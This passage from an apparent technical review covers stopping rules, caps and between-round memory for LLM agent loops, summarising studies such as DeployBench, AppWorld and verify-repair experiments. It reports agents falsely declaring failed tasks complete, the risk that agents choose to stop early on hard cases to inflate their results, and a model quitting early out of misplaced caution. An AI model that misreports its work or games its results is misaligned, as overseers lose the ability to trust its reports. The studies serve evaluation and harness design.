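When the score stops improving, a loop can explore or stop. The structured churn loop stops after 15 rounds in which it has saved nothing, or after round 50 at the latest. A loop that stops too early misses later improvements or returns unfinished work, while one that stops too late runs rounds that achieve nothing.

Stopping late can also lower quality, depending on what the loop returns. Karpathy's loop keeps the best version so far, so extra rounds do little harm beyond spending money and causing some overfitting to the validation data. A loop that keeps rewriting one answer and returns the last draft can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

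### Six kinds of rule and their errors

| The loop stops when | Too early if | Too late if |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches a set number of rounds | A hard task needs more rounds | The agent solved the task in round one |
| It has spent a set number of tokens | The agent used most of them to read long files | The agent takes many cheap steps that achieve nothing |
| The score has not improved for *k* rounds | A new approach needs more than *k* rounds to pay off | Tiny gains keep restarting the count |
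| Drafts stop changing in meaning | The agent keeps giving the same wrong answer | The agent keeps adding detail to a right one |
| An outside check passes | The check misses part of the task | The check rejects correct work |
| The agent says it is done | The agent overrates its work | The agent doesn't notice that it has succeeded |

Agent frameworks often combine the agent's own statement that it is finished with a cap on turns. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how seventeen frameworks decide whether to continue. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a run ends when the model returns text of the required type and requests no tools. In Hugging Face's smolagents, the model ends a run by calling a tool named `final_answer`. The survey treats the cap as a backstop, and reaching it is not evidence that the task is complete.

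### When the agent decides that it has finished

Agents often stop too early because they wrongly judge the task complete. In *DeployBench* (2026), agents installed and ran the software behind research papers. The agent itself ended 102 of the 181 failed runs, and it reported success in 60 of those. In all 32 of the false success reports from GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent had run a meaningful check, but it had tested the wrong thing, missed a requirement or written a test weaker than the official one. Ralph's completion phrase can fail in the same way, because the agent chooses its own checks.

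*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found the same problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly declare completion claimed success in 75.8 per cent of their failures. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after looking at very little.

Agents can also make the opposite error and fail to stop after reaching the goal. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents acted in a simulated physical environment and had to report when they had reached the goal. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached it in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this error in only 4 episodes.

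An agent's stopping point may also depend more on its habits than on the state of the task. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to play games such as StarCraft II, with no stated budget or deadline. Each model tended to stop at a transcript length typical of that model, unless its results saturated, in which case it polished its work further and stopped earlier.

Stopping early can worsen results, as a study of compiler optimisation shows. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025), a language model tried to speed up the loops in numerical programs by proposing changes, such as running parts of a loop in parallel. The compiler rejected any change that would alter the program's results and measured the speed of the rest. The model could end the session with a command, and tended to do so after a large gain or several failures in a row.

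When the model tried to stop, the harness could refuse and ask for more ideas. It had to keep the model going past its fifth attempt to stop to match the result of 30 iterations. The typical speed-up was 2.15 times after 10 iterations, 2.68 after 30 and 3.06 after 75, so later rounds still helped, but by less and less. Merouani and colleagues attribute some of the early exits to caution about harmful changes. That caution is misplaced here, because the system returns the fastest version it has found and a bad attempt only wastes time. The main model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, and newer models may not stop as early.

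Continuing doesn't always help. When Srinivasan and Paragiri's monitor reopened a finished search, the agent found nothing better. But there is another reason to let the harness decide when to stop. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), which describes an agent that repairs programs for AI chips, points out that an agent allowed to negotiate when it stops could quit hard cases early and inflate its overall results.

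### Agents that recognise a dead end and continue

An agent can judge that it is making no progress and still not stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separated agents' judgments of their search results from what they did next. The agents answered questions that required facts from two articles. For each question, they could search a knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. They had eight actions, including the final answer.

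The researchers controlled when the search tool failed. A failed search returned a paragraph from another question's knowledge base, which was almost always useless. The task had six versions, in which the tool never failed, always failed, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or failed from the third result on. Neither giving up at once nor always continuing works well in all six.

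After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the last result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the run. They tested seven agents: four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to search.

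Where the researchers recorded judgments, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. They rarely acted on this. The table covers questions on which the tool failed throughout and the agent had judged five results in a row useless:

| Agent | Questions | Agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
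| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

Otherwise they nearly always searched until the budget ran out, although answering would have been better. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 questions right from memory alone. The three smallest models would have succeeded 15 to 17 per cent of the time by answering at that point, but succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time by continuing.

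The agents might have kept searching because they expected the next search to work. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked three of them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, so a mistaken belief that more searching would help can't be the whole explanation.

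### Comparing two histories at the same step

An agent might answer after five useless results because they were useless, or because it always answers around the sixth action. To tell these apart, the researchers compared histories of the same length. Here are two examples, each with five results so far:

| Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | useless | useless | useless | useless | useless |
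| History B | useless | useful | useless | useless | useless |

In both histories the agent has used five actions and the latest result was useless. An agent that watches only the clock or the deadline is equally likely to answer in either. An agent that responds to the run of useless results should answer more often in A, where the tool has never worked. The time-matched contrast is the difference:

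`Δ = P(answer | history like A) − P(answer | history like B)`

If an agent answers in 60 per cent of histories like A and 20 per cent of those like B, Δ is +0.40. The researchers pooled decisions after three to six results and left out the last action, when every agent has a reason to answer. Their original measure compared late decisions with early ones. A simulated agent that always answered at the sixth action scored +0.50 on that measure and zero on the time-matched contrast.

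A negative Δ is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agent sensibly answers in history B after already finding something useful. In a statistical model that separates the effect of useful findings from that of useless judgments, each further useless judgment lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

### The same rule in the prompt and in the harness

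The researchers then gave the agents more help. One prompt contained the rule itself: after five useless results in a row, stop searching and answer from your own knowledge. In another version, the harness enforced this rule. It counted the agent's judgments, and after five useless results in a row it allowed only the final answer. The table gives the average success rate over the six versions of the task, with Δ in brackets:

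| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Rule in the prompt | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
| Running count shown | 36.0% (−0.24) | 26.6% (−0.14) | 42.6% (−0.15) | not tested |
| Budget stated | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
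| Rule enforced | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Budget stated, rule enforced | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

When the rule was in the prompt, two models partly followed it and two answered early regardless of what they had found. Showing the agents their own running count also did not make them use it to decide when to stop. The positive Δ under the enforced rule is expected, since the harness makes the agent answer in histories like A. The gain in success is more informative. It was 2.6 to 6.4 points for these four models and 9.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

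But if success is the only measure, the enforced rule is unnecessary, because simply stating the budget in the prompt worked about as well for three of the models and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt said that the agent had eight actions and that failing to answer would count as wrong, and it allowed answers from memory. A counter showed how many actions remained.

Doubling the budget to 16 actions shows the difference. The table covers the version in which the tool failed throughout, and each cell gives the figure for 8 actions and then for 16:

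| Agent | Budget stated: median action of answer | Budget stated: tool calls | Rule enforced: median action of answer | Rule enforced: tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8, 16 | 6.8, 13.4 | 2, 2 | 2.8, 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8, 16 | 7.0, 14.4 | 6, 6 | 5.1, 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8, 16 | 5.8, 12.0 | 6, 6 | 5.1, 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6, 7 | 4.6, 6.7 | 6, 6 | 5.0, 5.0 |

The three smaller models had been stopping because of the budget limit. With twice the budget, they made about twice as many useless calls, and their success on the three versions tested rose by less than two points. A stated budget is therefore a good rule when calls use few resources and the limit is low, but an agent with a limit of 200 calls might use nearly all of them on a broken tool. The enforced rule adds calls because the harness requests a judgment after every result. For models that comment on each result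 in their reasoning, a simple keyword search could find the judgment there, which made most of these extra calls unnecessary.

A harness can also wait to mention the budget until it is running low. In *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026), the harness began warning the agent after it had used 65 per cent of its budget. This was tested on 217 questions chosen because Gemini 3.1 Pro had searched without ever answering them. With the warnings, the model answered all of them and used about 12 per cent fewer tokens on average.

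The enforced rule works even without the model's own judgments. A short program that labeled a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well as the agent's judgments, and a random signal did only slightly worse. The rule's threshold matters more than the source of the signal. The researchers set it to five for tools that recover after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five, the rule stopped the attempts just too soon, lowering Qwen3-8B's score by 21.3 points and Qwen3-32B's by 13.7.

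Stronger models may need the rule less. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence, although it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. More reasoning did not fix the problem for Qwen3-32B, which in thinking mode stopped too early instead of too late. It answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions with a broken tool, but when the tool recovered after two failures, it still answered before getting any real result on 47 per cent.

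### When another round does more harm than good

In the search task, a late stop wastes calls. In a loop that keeps rewriting its answer, it can make the answer wrong. Suppose a round fixes a wrong answer with chance *r* and breaks a right one with chance *h*. If a share *q* of answers is right before the round, the share changes by:

`change = r(1 − q) − hq`

This is positive only while *q* is below *r*/(*r* + *h*). As an illustration, let *r* be 0.30 and *h* be 0.10, so the limit is 0.75. For 100 tasks:

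| Right before the round | Fixed | Broken | Right after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| 60 | 12 | 6 | 66 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 | 84 |

The same repair step that helps a weak agent harms a strong one. To improve on 90 right answers, the step would have to break fewer than one in thirty of them. This calculation assumes that the loop revises every answer, so a good verifier changes the result by keeping the loop from revising right answers.

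Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, measured the chances of fixing a wrong answer and breaking a right one in loops where one model call checks an answer and another repairs it. In an ordinary loop on school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B fixed 42 per cent of wrong answers in the first round and broke 2 per cent of right ones. These rates put the limit on accuracy at about 95 per cent. Five rounds of repair raised accuracy from 74.0 to 87.5 per cent.

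They then introduced a fault by giving the repairing model a copy of the problem with a changed number or condition, while the checking model and the final grading used the original. In one experiment, the fault began in round 3. The share of correct answers rose from 0.45 to 0.87 in the first two rounds, then fell to 0.12 by round 6. With independent new attempts on the same budget, the share stayed between 0.47 and 0.85.

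The researchers caused this collapse, so it shows how much damage one fault can do when each round rewrites the last round's result, not that loops naturally decline. In real use, an agent might similarly summarise its instructions wrongly and then revise its work to fit the summary, which was Huntley's worry about long sessions.

One problem shows how the errors combine. A customer pays for every 10 minutes of use, and the first answer, 75 dollars, was right. It passed only four of eight checks, so the loop sent it for repair. The altered copy had 17 minutes instead of 10, and the repaired answer was 40 dollars. That answer passed six of eight checks, and the loop returned it.

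### A stopping rule for unreliable checks

Wu and colleagues' method, VRR-Stop, applies the limit to each answer separately:

1. The verifier checks the answer eight times.
2. The software combines the votes with the verifier's known error rates and estimates the chance that the answer is right.
3. If this chance is below *r*/(*r* + *h*), the loop repairs the answer and checks it again. Otherwise it returns the answer.
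4. The loop makes at most five repairs.

With the fault present from the start, Qwen2.5-3B fixed 32 per cent of wrong answers and broke 79 per cent of right ones, so the limit was 29 per cent. Before any checks, 70 per cent of its answers were right. Given the measured error rates, an answer with five votes out of eight has about a 75 per cent chance of being right, and one with four votes has about a 27 per cent chance. The rule would therefore return the five-vote answer and repair the four-vote answer, which falls below the limit.

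To use the method, a developer needs error rates for both models. The software estimates the verifier's rates from its votes alone, but *r* and *h* require up to 300 repairs with known correct answers. Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler fallback, VRR-Guard, which keeps the original answer unless a later one gets at least five more votes out of eight. These are the final shares of right answers:

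| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no fault | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered problem | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B, altered problem | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered problem | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The paper's headline figure is VRR-Stop's gain of 60.6 points over the five-repair loop in the second row. That loop is easy to beat because it ignores the verifier and rewrites even answers that every check accepts. Returning the first answer that wins a majority of votes scored 69.0 per cent. VRR-Stop beat making no repairs by 2.2 points, which could be chance. In the first row, where repair worked, the plain loop did best.

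The method failed when Llama-3-8B was the verifier. The model accepted 39 per cent of right answers and 36 per cent of wrong ones, so its votes carried almost no information. The software estimated that the model rejected only 8 per cent of right answers, when the true figure was 61 per cent. It therefore gave too much weight to rejections and sent right answers to a repairing model, which broke 94 per cent of them. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27 per cent with 120 samples to 8 per cent with 300. A team should first measure how often the verifier accepts answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong, and should not repair answers on its advice if the two rates are nearly the same.

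### Drafts that stop changing

A loop can stop without a verifier's verdict once revisions no longer change anything. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this rule on a loop where one model call writes an answer and another criticises it. The usual rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds regardless of the text, which wastes tokens on easy questions and may cut off hard ones. Shrivastava's software computes an embedding of each draft's meaning and stops the loop when the distance between consecutive drafts is below 0.06 twice in a row.

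One question asked whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. The correct answer is no. The drafts developed as follows:

| Round | Words | Distance from previous draft | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The rule stopped the loop after round 4, two rounds before the usual limit of six. By then the answer to a yes-or-no question was ten times as long as the first draft.

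An earlier version of the project included a theorem that the drafts would converge. It treated each revision as a contraction, which always brings two different drafts closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction leads to a single fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew the theorem because nothing shows that a language model's revisions have such a factor, and because the same input can produce different drafts. The remaining proof shows only that the loop ends, which follows from its cap on rounds. Measured distances fell on average, but they fell at every step in only about 5 per cent of runs, so the rule waits for two small distances.

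On 60 test questions, the rule used 38 per cent fewer tokens than six rounds, with a quality score only 0.004 lower. Two simpler rules did better: always stopping after three rounds saved 53 per cent of tokens at the same quality, and returning the first draft saved 86 per cent. Returning the first draft also had the highest average score of any practical rule, 0.700 against 0.670 for six rounds, though this difference could be chance. A fuller version of the original rule also asked a model to judge every draft, and because of the judging it used 129 per cent more tokens than six rounds.

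Choosing each question's best-scoring draft afterwards would have given 0.785. Shrivastava concludes that finding the best round is the real open problem. But part of this gap is probably luck, because the quality scores came from a small, noisy model. The questions also had short answers that often needed no revision, so longer writing tasks would be a fairer test of the rule.

### How long to wait for progress

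In data science, the loop usually has a score, so the natural rule is to stop after *k* rounds without improvement. Machine learning engineers call *k* the patience. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) traces the rule to model training, where engineers stop once validation performance no longer improves. For agents that keep revising their own files, the paper argues that the decision to stop should be based on repeatedly comparing versions on the same validation cases. The loop must also select which earlier version to return.

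Patience has to be long enough for a new approach to produce results, and many of Hu and colleagues' runs set a new best score after a long stall. In a loop that also explores, the wait should cover at least one complete attempt at something new. If the churn loop starts a new kind of model every ten rounds and gives it three rounds to develop, it needs a patience of at least 12 rounds to guarantee a complete attempt, so its limit of 15 is just long enough.

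A more complex stopping rule may do no better than a simple one. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) tested a program search called FlashEvolve with two fixed stopping rules, and then with a learned policy that chose the action with the highest expected gain per token. The learned-policy version scored lowest of all the searches on programming contests that were not used during development.

### Loops with no effective limit

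Any of these rules can fail to stop a loop, so the loop also needs a hard cap. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for missing caps in 6,549 Python projects that use LLM agents. Without running the code, their tool traces paths that lead back to another model or tool call and checks whether a cap covers the whole path. It reported 74 missing caps, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects.

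That is 0.7 per cent of the projects, but the true share is higher, because the researchers found seven more cases that the tool had missed. The scan shows only that these loops could run forever. The most common patterns were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14).

Many of these loops exit only when the model produces the right kind of output. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the code calls the model until it returns a tool request or some usable text. If the reply is empty, the code adds a message asking for a real output and tries again. This usually works, but if the model keeps returning empty replies, nothing stops the loop, and the context grows with every attempt.

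A limit can also leave part of an agent's work uncapped. Hou and colleagues give the example of a limit on an inner agent that doesn't cover the outer loop that keeps restarting it. The churn loop has the reverse problem, because it caps the number of rounds at 50 but not the tool calls within each round. The chip-program agent in *Don't Regenerate, Debug* has limits at several levels: 240 turns per session, 600 turns per task, five rounds of repair and a time limit. At most three of the repair rounds can go to build errors, which leaves at least two for other kinds of failure.

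Even a well-placed cap doesn't show how good the result is. *Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore gives every run one of five endings. "Done" means that a check passed, "halt" that the budget ran out first, "pause" that the run is waiting for a person's approval, "killed" that an emergency stop ended it, and "error" that the check couldn't produce a verdict. The churn loop should likewise record why it stopped. A larger budget may be worthwhile for a run that was still improving when it reached round 50, but probably not for one that saved nothing in its last 15 rounds.

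## What is carried from one round to the next

Between rounds, a loop can keep the workspace and the whole chat context, replace the conversation with a summary, keep only the files, or discard everything.

### Four choices and their costs

| What the loop keeps | What the next round starts with | How a failure can recur |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | The files and the whole conversation | The agent overlooks the failure in a long history, or copies it |
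| A summary | The files and a shortened conversation | The summary leaves the failure out |
| Only files | The files and an empty context | No file mentions the failure |
| Nothing | An empty workspace and an empty context | The agent has no way of knowing about it |

To compare the costs, suppose that each round of the churn loop produces 20,000 tokens of conversation and that `train.py` is 5,000 tokens long. A summary takes 1,500 tokens, and each entry in a record of attempts takes 150. The agent then has to read this much old text at the start of a round:

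| What the loop keeps | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 80,000 | 180,000 | 900,000 |
| A summary, plus `train.py` | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 58,500 |
| Only files: `train.py` and the record | 5,150 | 5,600 | 6,350 | 51,750 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures cover one model call per round. The harness sends the whole context again with every call, so with 20 calls per round, sending the full history would use 18 million tokens. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't shorten the context. By round 10, the history is longer than the 170,000 tokens that Huntley considers usable.

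### A record of attempts

Keeping only files works if the files record what has failed. In a post on long scientific computing jobs, Anthropic recommends a progress file that serves as lab notes. It should list the current status, completed tasks, failed approaches and why they failed, accuracy at key points, and known limitations. Anthropic calls the failed approaches the most important part, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. In a sample entry, the agent notes that it switched equation solvers because the first couldn't handle the system.

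A loop that tests many competing ideas needs more detail. An entry for the churn task could look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| What was tried | Neural network in place of boosted trees, round 7 | Finding duplicates |
| Why | It might find combinations of columns that the trees miss | Showing which idea the attempt tested |
| Result | AUC 0.801, against 0.840 for the saved model | Comparing attempts |
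| Diagnosis | Training was unstable because the columns have very different scales | Suggesting a repair |
| What it rules out | Neural networks on unscaled columns | Limiting the conclusion |

Suppose an agent with an empty context proposes a neural network in round 19. In the plain loop, the agent trains the same network as in round 7 and gets about 0.801 again. In a structured loop, the harness can ask for the proposal before it allows an edit, search the record, send the agent the entry from round 7, and ask what will be different this time. If the agent answers that it will scale the columns first, the attempt is new and can go ahead. If the agent can't name a difference, the harness refuses the proposal and saves a training run.

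A shorter entry, such as "neural network: failed", would also have blocked the better attempt. The last field therefore needs the most care. The harness can fill in the result, but the diagnosis is the agent's opinion, and a wrong one can stop the agent from trying a good approach for the rest of the run. An append-only file, like the log in *Hard to Fool*, at least prevents a later agent from deleting the evidence.

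### How Anthropic hands over work between sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a complete design based on files. In the first session, an "initializer" agent with its own prompt sets up the environment for its successors. Each later session runs a coding agent that makes a limited amount of progress and leaves a structured update. A new agent reads `claude-progress.txt` and the git history to find out how far the work has got.

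In a later post, Anthropic compares two ways to handle a context that is filling up. Compaction summarises the earlier conversation so that the same agent can continue. A context reset starts a new agent with an empty context and a handoff file that describes the state of the work and the next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't solve the problem. Resets did, but they made the harness slower and more complicated, and the new agent could continue properly only if the handoff file contained enough information.

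The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped doing this. The engineer who wrote the post dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". This is engineering experience, not a controlled comparison, but it shows the best choice can change with a single model release.

### A short record in place of the history

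*The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) tested whether a short record can replace the history of a search. The agents answered questions by searching long conversations (the LoCoMo data set), Wikipedia passages (MuSiQue) or code repositories (SWE-QA-Pro). All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model.

MuSiQue questions require several facts in sequence. One asks for the mother of the screenwriter of the film *WarGames*. An agent that kept its full history found a passage in round 2 that named her as Jane Greer. In rounds 8 to 10, its reasoning no longer mentioned the screenwriters' mothers, and its final answer was wrong.

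The researchers took four existing harnesses and wiped the memory of three of them after every step, so that the agent saw only the question and the latest search result. (The fourth, Iter-RetGen, keeps no memory anyway.) They then added a record of what the agent knew and what it still had to find out:

1. After each search, a separate model call reads the result and the current record.
2. It adds new facts and updates the open questions.
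3. When the record reaches ten items, another call merges and prunes them to about six.
4. The agent receives this record in place of the earlier search results.

One version of the record had fixed fields for facts and open questions, and the other was free text. These are the scores on MuSiQue, where 100 is the maximum:

| Harness | Original memory | Record in free text | Record with fixed fields | Memory wiped |
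|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 14.4 | 25.9 | 21.1 | 9.0 |
| ReAct | 29.6 | 36.8 | 30.1 | 12.2 |
| MemGPT | 31.4 | 34.4 | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| Iter-RetGen | 37.1 | 39.6 | 33.8 | – |

The paper's headline gain of 11.4 points was for IRCoT, the weakest harness. The other three harnesses gained between 2.5 and 7.2 points. Even with the record, IRCoT scored well below Iter-RetGen without one. On the other two data sets, the free-text record had smaller effects, ranging from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 1.4, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

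Free text beat fixed fields in 11 of the 12 combinations of harness and data set. The prompt for the fixed fields told the model to state precisely what it had not found. In the two harnesses the researchers checked, between 38 and 57 per cent of the "open questions" turned into statements that there was no evidence. This may have made agents give up too easily. On LoCoMo, fixed fields raised ReAct's score by 4.6 points on unanswerable questions and lowered it by 1.4 on answerable ones. Free text lowered its score by 6.4 points on unanswerable questions and raised it by 5.8 on answerable ones.

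The attempt record in the churn loop could have the same problem. If no agent has tested whether spending helps, the entry "no evidence that spending helps" still sounds like a finding, whereas "Spending since joining: not yet tried" gives the next agent something to do.

### Checking whether a search is exhausted

Kausik and colleagues also added a stopping rule that needs no model call. After each search, software computes two numbers:

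`similarity = words in both queries / words in either query`

`novelty = passages not seen before / passages retrieved`

Suppose an agent searches for "retention calls before cancellation" and then for "retention calls after cancellation". The queries share three of their five distinct words, so the similarity is 0.6. If only one of the five retrieved passages is new, the novelty is 0.2. The rule treats a search as stagnant if similarity is at least 0.6 and novelty is at most 0.3. After two stagnant rounds in a row, the harness makes the agent answer.

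The table shows the effect on the original harnesses, without the new record. Each cell gives the tokens saved, with the change in score in brackets:

| Harness | LoCoMo | MuSiQue | SWE-QA-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 13% (+3.3) | 9% (+5.7) | 39% (+16.2) |
| ReAct | −2% (+0.2) | −2% (+0.8) | −3% (+2.3) |
| MemGPT | 6% (−0.1) | 31% (+1.8) | 45% (+2.2) |
| Iter-RetGen | −8% (−5.2) | −1% (−2.6) | 0% (−0.7) |

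The paper's headline saving of 39 per cent is for IRCoT on code questions, where the rule ended 80 per cent of runs early. Without the rule, at least half of the runs reached the ten-round limit, so some of the 16-point gain may come from the separate request for a final answer rather than from stopping early. ReAct saved nothing because its searches seldom became stagnant. Iter-RetGen also saved nothing, because it always runs four rounds and the rule could fire only in the last one.

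The rule and the record partly serve the same purpose. When IRCoT had the free-text record, the rule fired in only 38 per cent of runs on code questions and saved 17 per cent of tokens.

Asking a model whether the search had stalled worked worse. When the prompt told the model to continue by default, IRCoT used 159 per cent more tokens on code questions and scored 3.3 points lower. A neutral prompt reduced token use by 56 per cent but lowered the score by 5.0 points.

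Nearly identical searches return nearly identical passages, but the rule would be less safe in the churn loop, where two nearly identical training programs can get quite different scores.

### Testing a note before keeping it

A record can contain bad advice, and every later agent that reads the advice may follow it. Jiang and Huang (2026), in *AgentBrew*, therefore test each note before they keep it. Their notes carry lessons from training tasks to new tasks, so they have to be more general than a record of attempts on one task:

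1. A weak model, Qwen3-14B, attempts a training task.
2. If it fails, a stronger model (DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1) reads the failed attempt, but not the correct answer, and writes a note. The note says when it applies, what to do, and in which steps.
3. The weak model tries the same task again with the note.
4. If it succeeds, a "curator" agent checks for duplicates and stores the note. If it fails, the stronger model can revise the note until the retries run out, and then the loop discards it.

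One note contains advice to cancel common factors in a fraction before working out a factorial, with an exception for fractions that have no common factors.

Jiang and Huang call steps 3 and 4 a Ralph loop. They compared the full system with a version that skipped the retries, using 1,000 training tasks from each of two sets of mathematics problems. MATH contains competition problems and GSM8K school arithmetic:

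| | MATH, with retries | MATH, without | GSM8K, with retries | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed training tasks | 78 | 104 | 87 | 124 |
| Failures that produced a stored note | 48 | 28 | 66 | 48 |
| Failures whose note the curator rejected | 30 | 76 | 21 | 76 |
| Accuracy on test problems | 75.96% | 75.58% | 88.17% | 84.61% |

The failures seem to include tasks that the model solved on a retry, since the stored and rejected notes add up to exactly the number of failures. If so, the lower failure counts probably mean that the tested notes helped with later training tasks.

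On the test problems, the retries made a clear difference only on GSM8K. Without notes, the weak model scored 71.66 per cent on MATH and 86.12 per cent on GSM8K. Untested notes therefore helped on MATH but lowered the score by 1.5 points on GSM8K, a gap that could be due to chance.

The test will also pass some useless notes, because a model that fails once may succeed on a second try without any help. Also retrying each task without the note would show how often this happens. Jiang and Huang write that every stored note has proved effective, but their table labels 20 of the 48 MATH notes and 22 of the 66 GSM8K notes "direct-write", the label it also uses for notes from the version without retries.

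Extra attempts can also help more than notes. In Reflexion, the weak model tries each test problem up to three times, with feedback after each try on whether its answer was right. It scored 80.06 per cent on MATH and 93.10 per cent on GSM8K. The agents with notes did not get this feedback, but a loop with a reliable verifier provides it anyway.

A team that changes models may need to retest its notes. When DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 replaced the weak model during training, the resulting notes were less useful to Qwen3-14B, which scored 74.92 per cent on MATH and 85.52 per cent on GSM8K.

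### Telling the agent what is still wrong

In *Constraint-Aware Corrective Memory for Language-Based Drug Discovery Agents*, Sun, Zhang and Meng (2026) tested a memory that carries a diagnosis between rounds of the same task. For each of 30 proteins, an agent must return at least five molecules that together meet requirements for predicted binding, novelty, variety and suitability as drugs. The agent has at most ten rounds, and in each one it can generate molecules, optimise them or filter them with code.

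The baseline, LIDDiA, adds everything that happens to one growing text. Corrective memory replaces this text with three parts:

- The first part is fixed and describes the protein and the requirements.
- The second describes up to four of the best sets of molecules so far, and the last three actions.
- The third contains up to three diagnoses of failed rounds, each with a suggested repair.

Ordinary software checks the molecules against each requirement and measures any shortfall. A model then writes the diagnosis from these figures. For the protein KIT, the diagnosis was that binding was too weak across the set as a whole, but that 24 molecules already met every individual threshold. The model suggested filtering for those and choosing a varied group of at least five. The diagnosis prevents another round of optimisation when the agent already has the molecules it needs.

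The table shows how many of the 30 proteins had a successful set of molecules after each number of rounds:

| Version | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDDiA, with raw history | 20 | 22 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Diagnosis given but not stored in memory | 18 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Memory without selection of diagnoses | 13 | 20 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Memory without compression of the search history | 24 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 29 |
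| Full corrective memory | 18 | 27 | 28 | 30 | 30 |

With the full memory, the agent kept solving new cases after round 2, when the baseline had almost stopped. Half of the eight-protein gain appears when the agent gets a diagnosis, even if the loop doesn't store it. Storing diagnoses without selecting the important ones did no better than not storing them. With only 30 proteins, differences of one or two could be due to chance.

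Some of the gain may come from something other than memory. In round 4 of the baseline's run on KIT, the software check reported that the molecules met all the requirements, but a model then judged that one requirement might not be met, and the agent continued. The baseline also had fewer successes after round 6 than after round 4, so it sometimes replaced a good set with a worse one. With corrective memory, the software check determines success. A fairer baseline would keep the raw history but determine success in the same way.

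The compact memory was also longer than the raw history for about the first five rounds. Sun and colleagues report 31 per cent fewer tokens per protein than in the baseline, but the saving came only from shorter runs (3.07 rounds on average, compared with 4.40). Each round used slightly more tokens and took about 50 per cent longer than a baseline round.

### A month with a very small memory

Much longer runs are possible with even less memory. In *Deep Researcher Agent*, Zhang (2026) describes a system that plans and runs machine learning experiments. It clears its conversation after every cycle and carries over at most 5,000 characters. Up to 3,000 of these are a project brief that a person writes and the agent can't change. The rest is a log of key results and the last 15 decisions.

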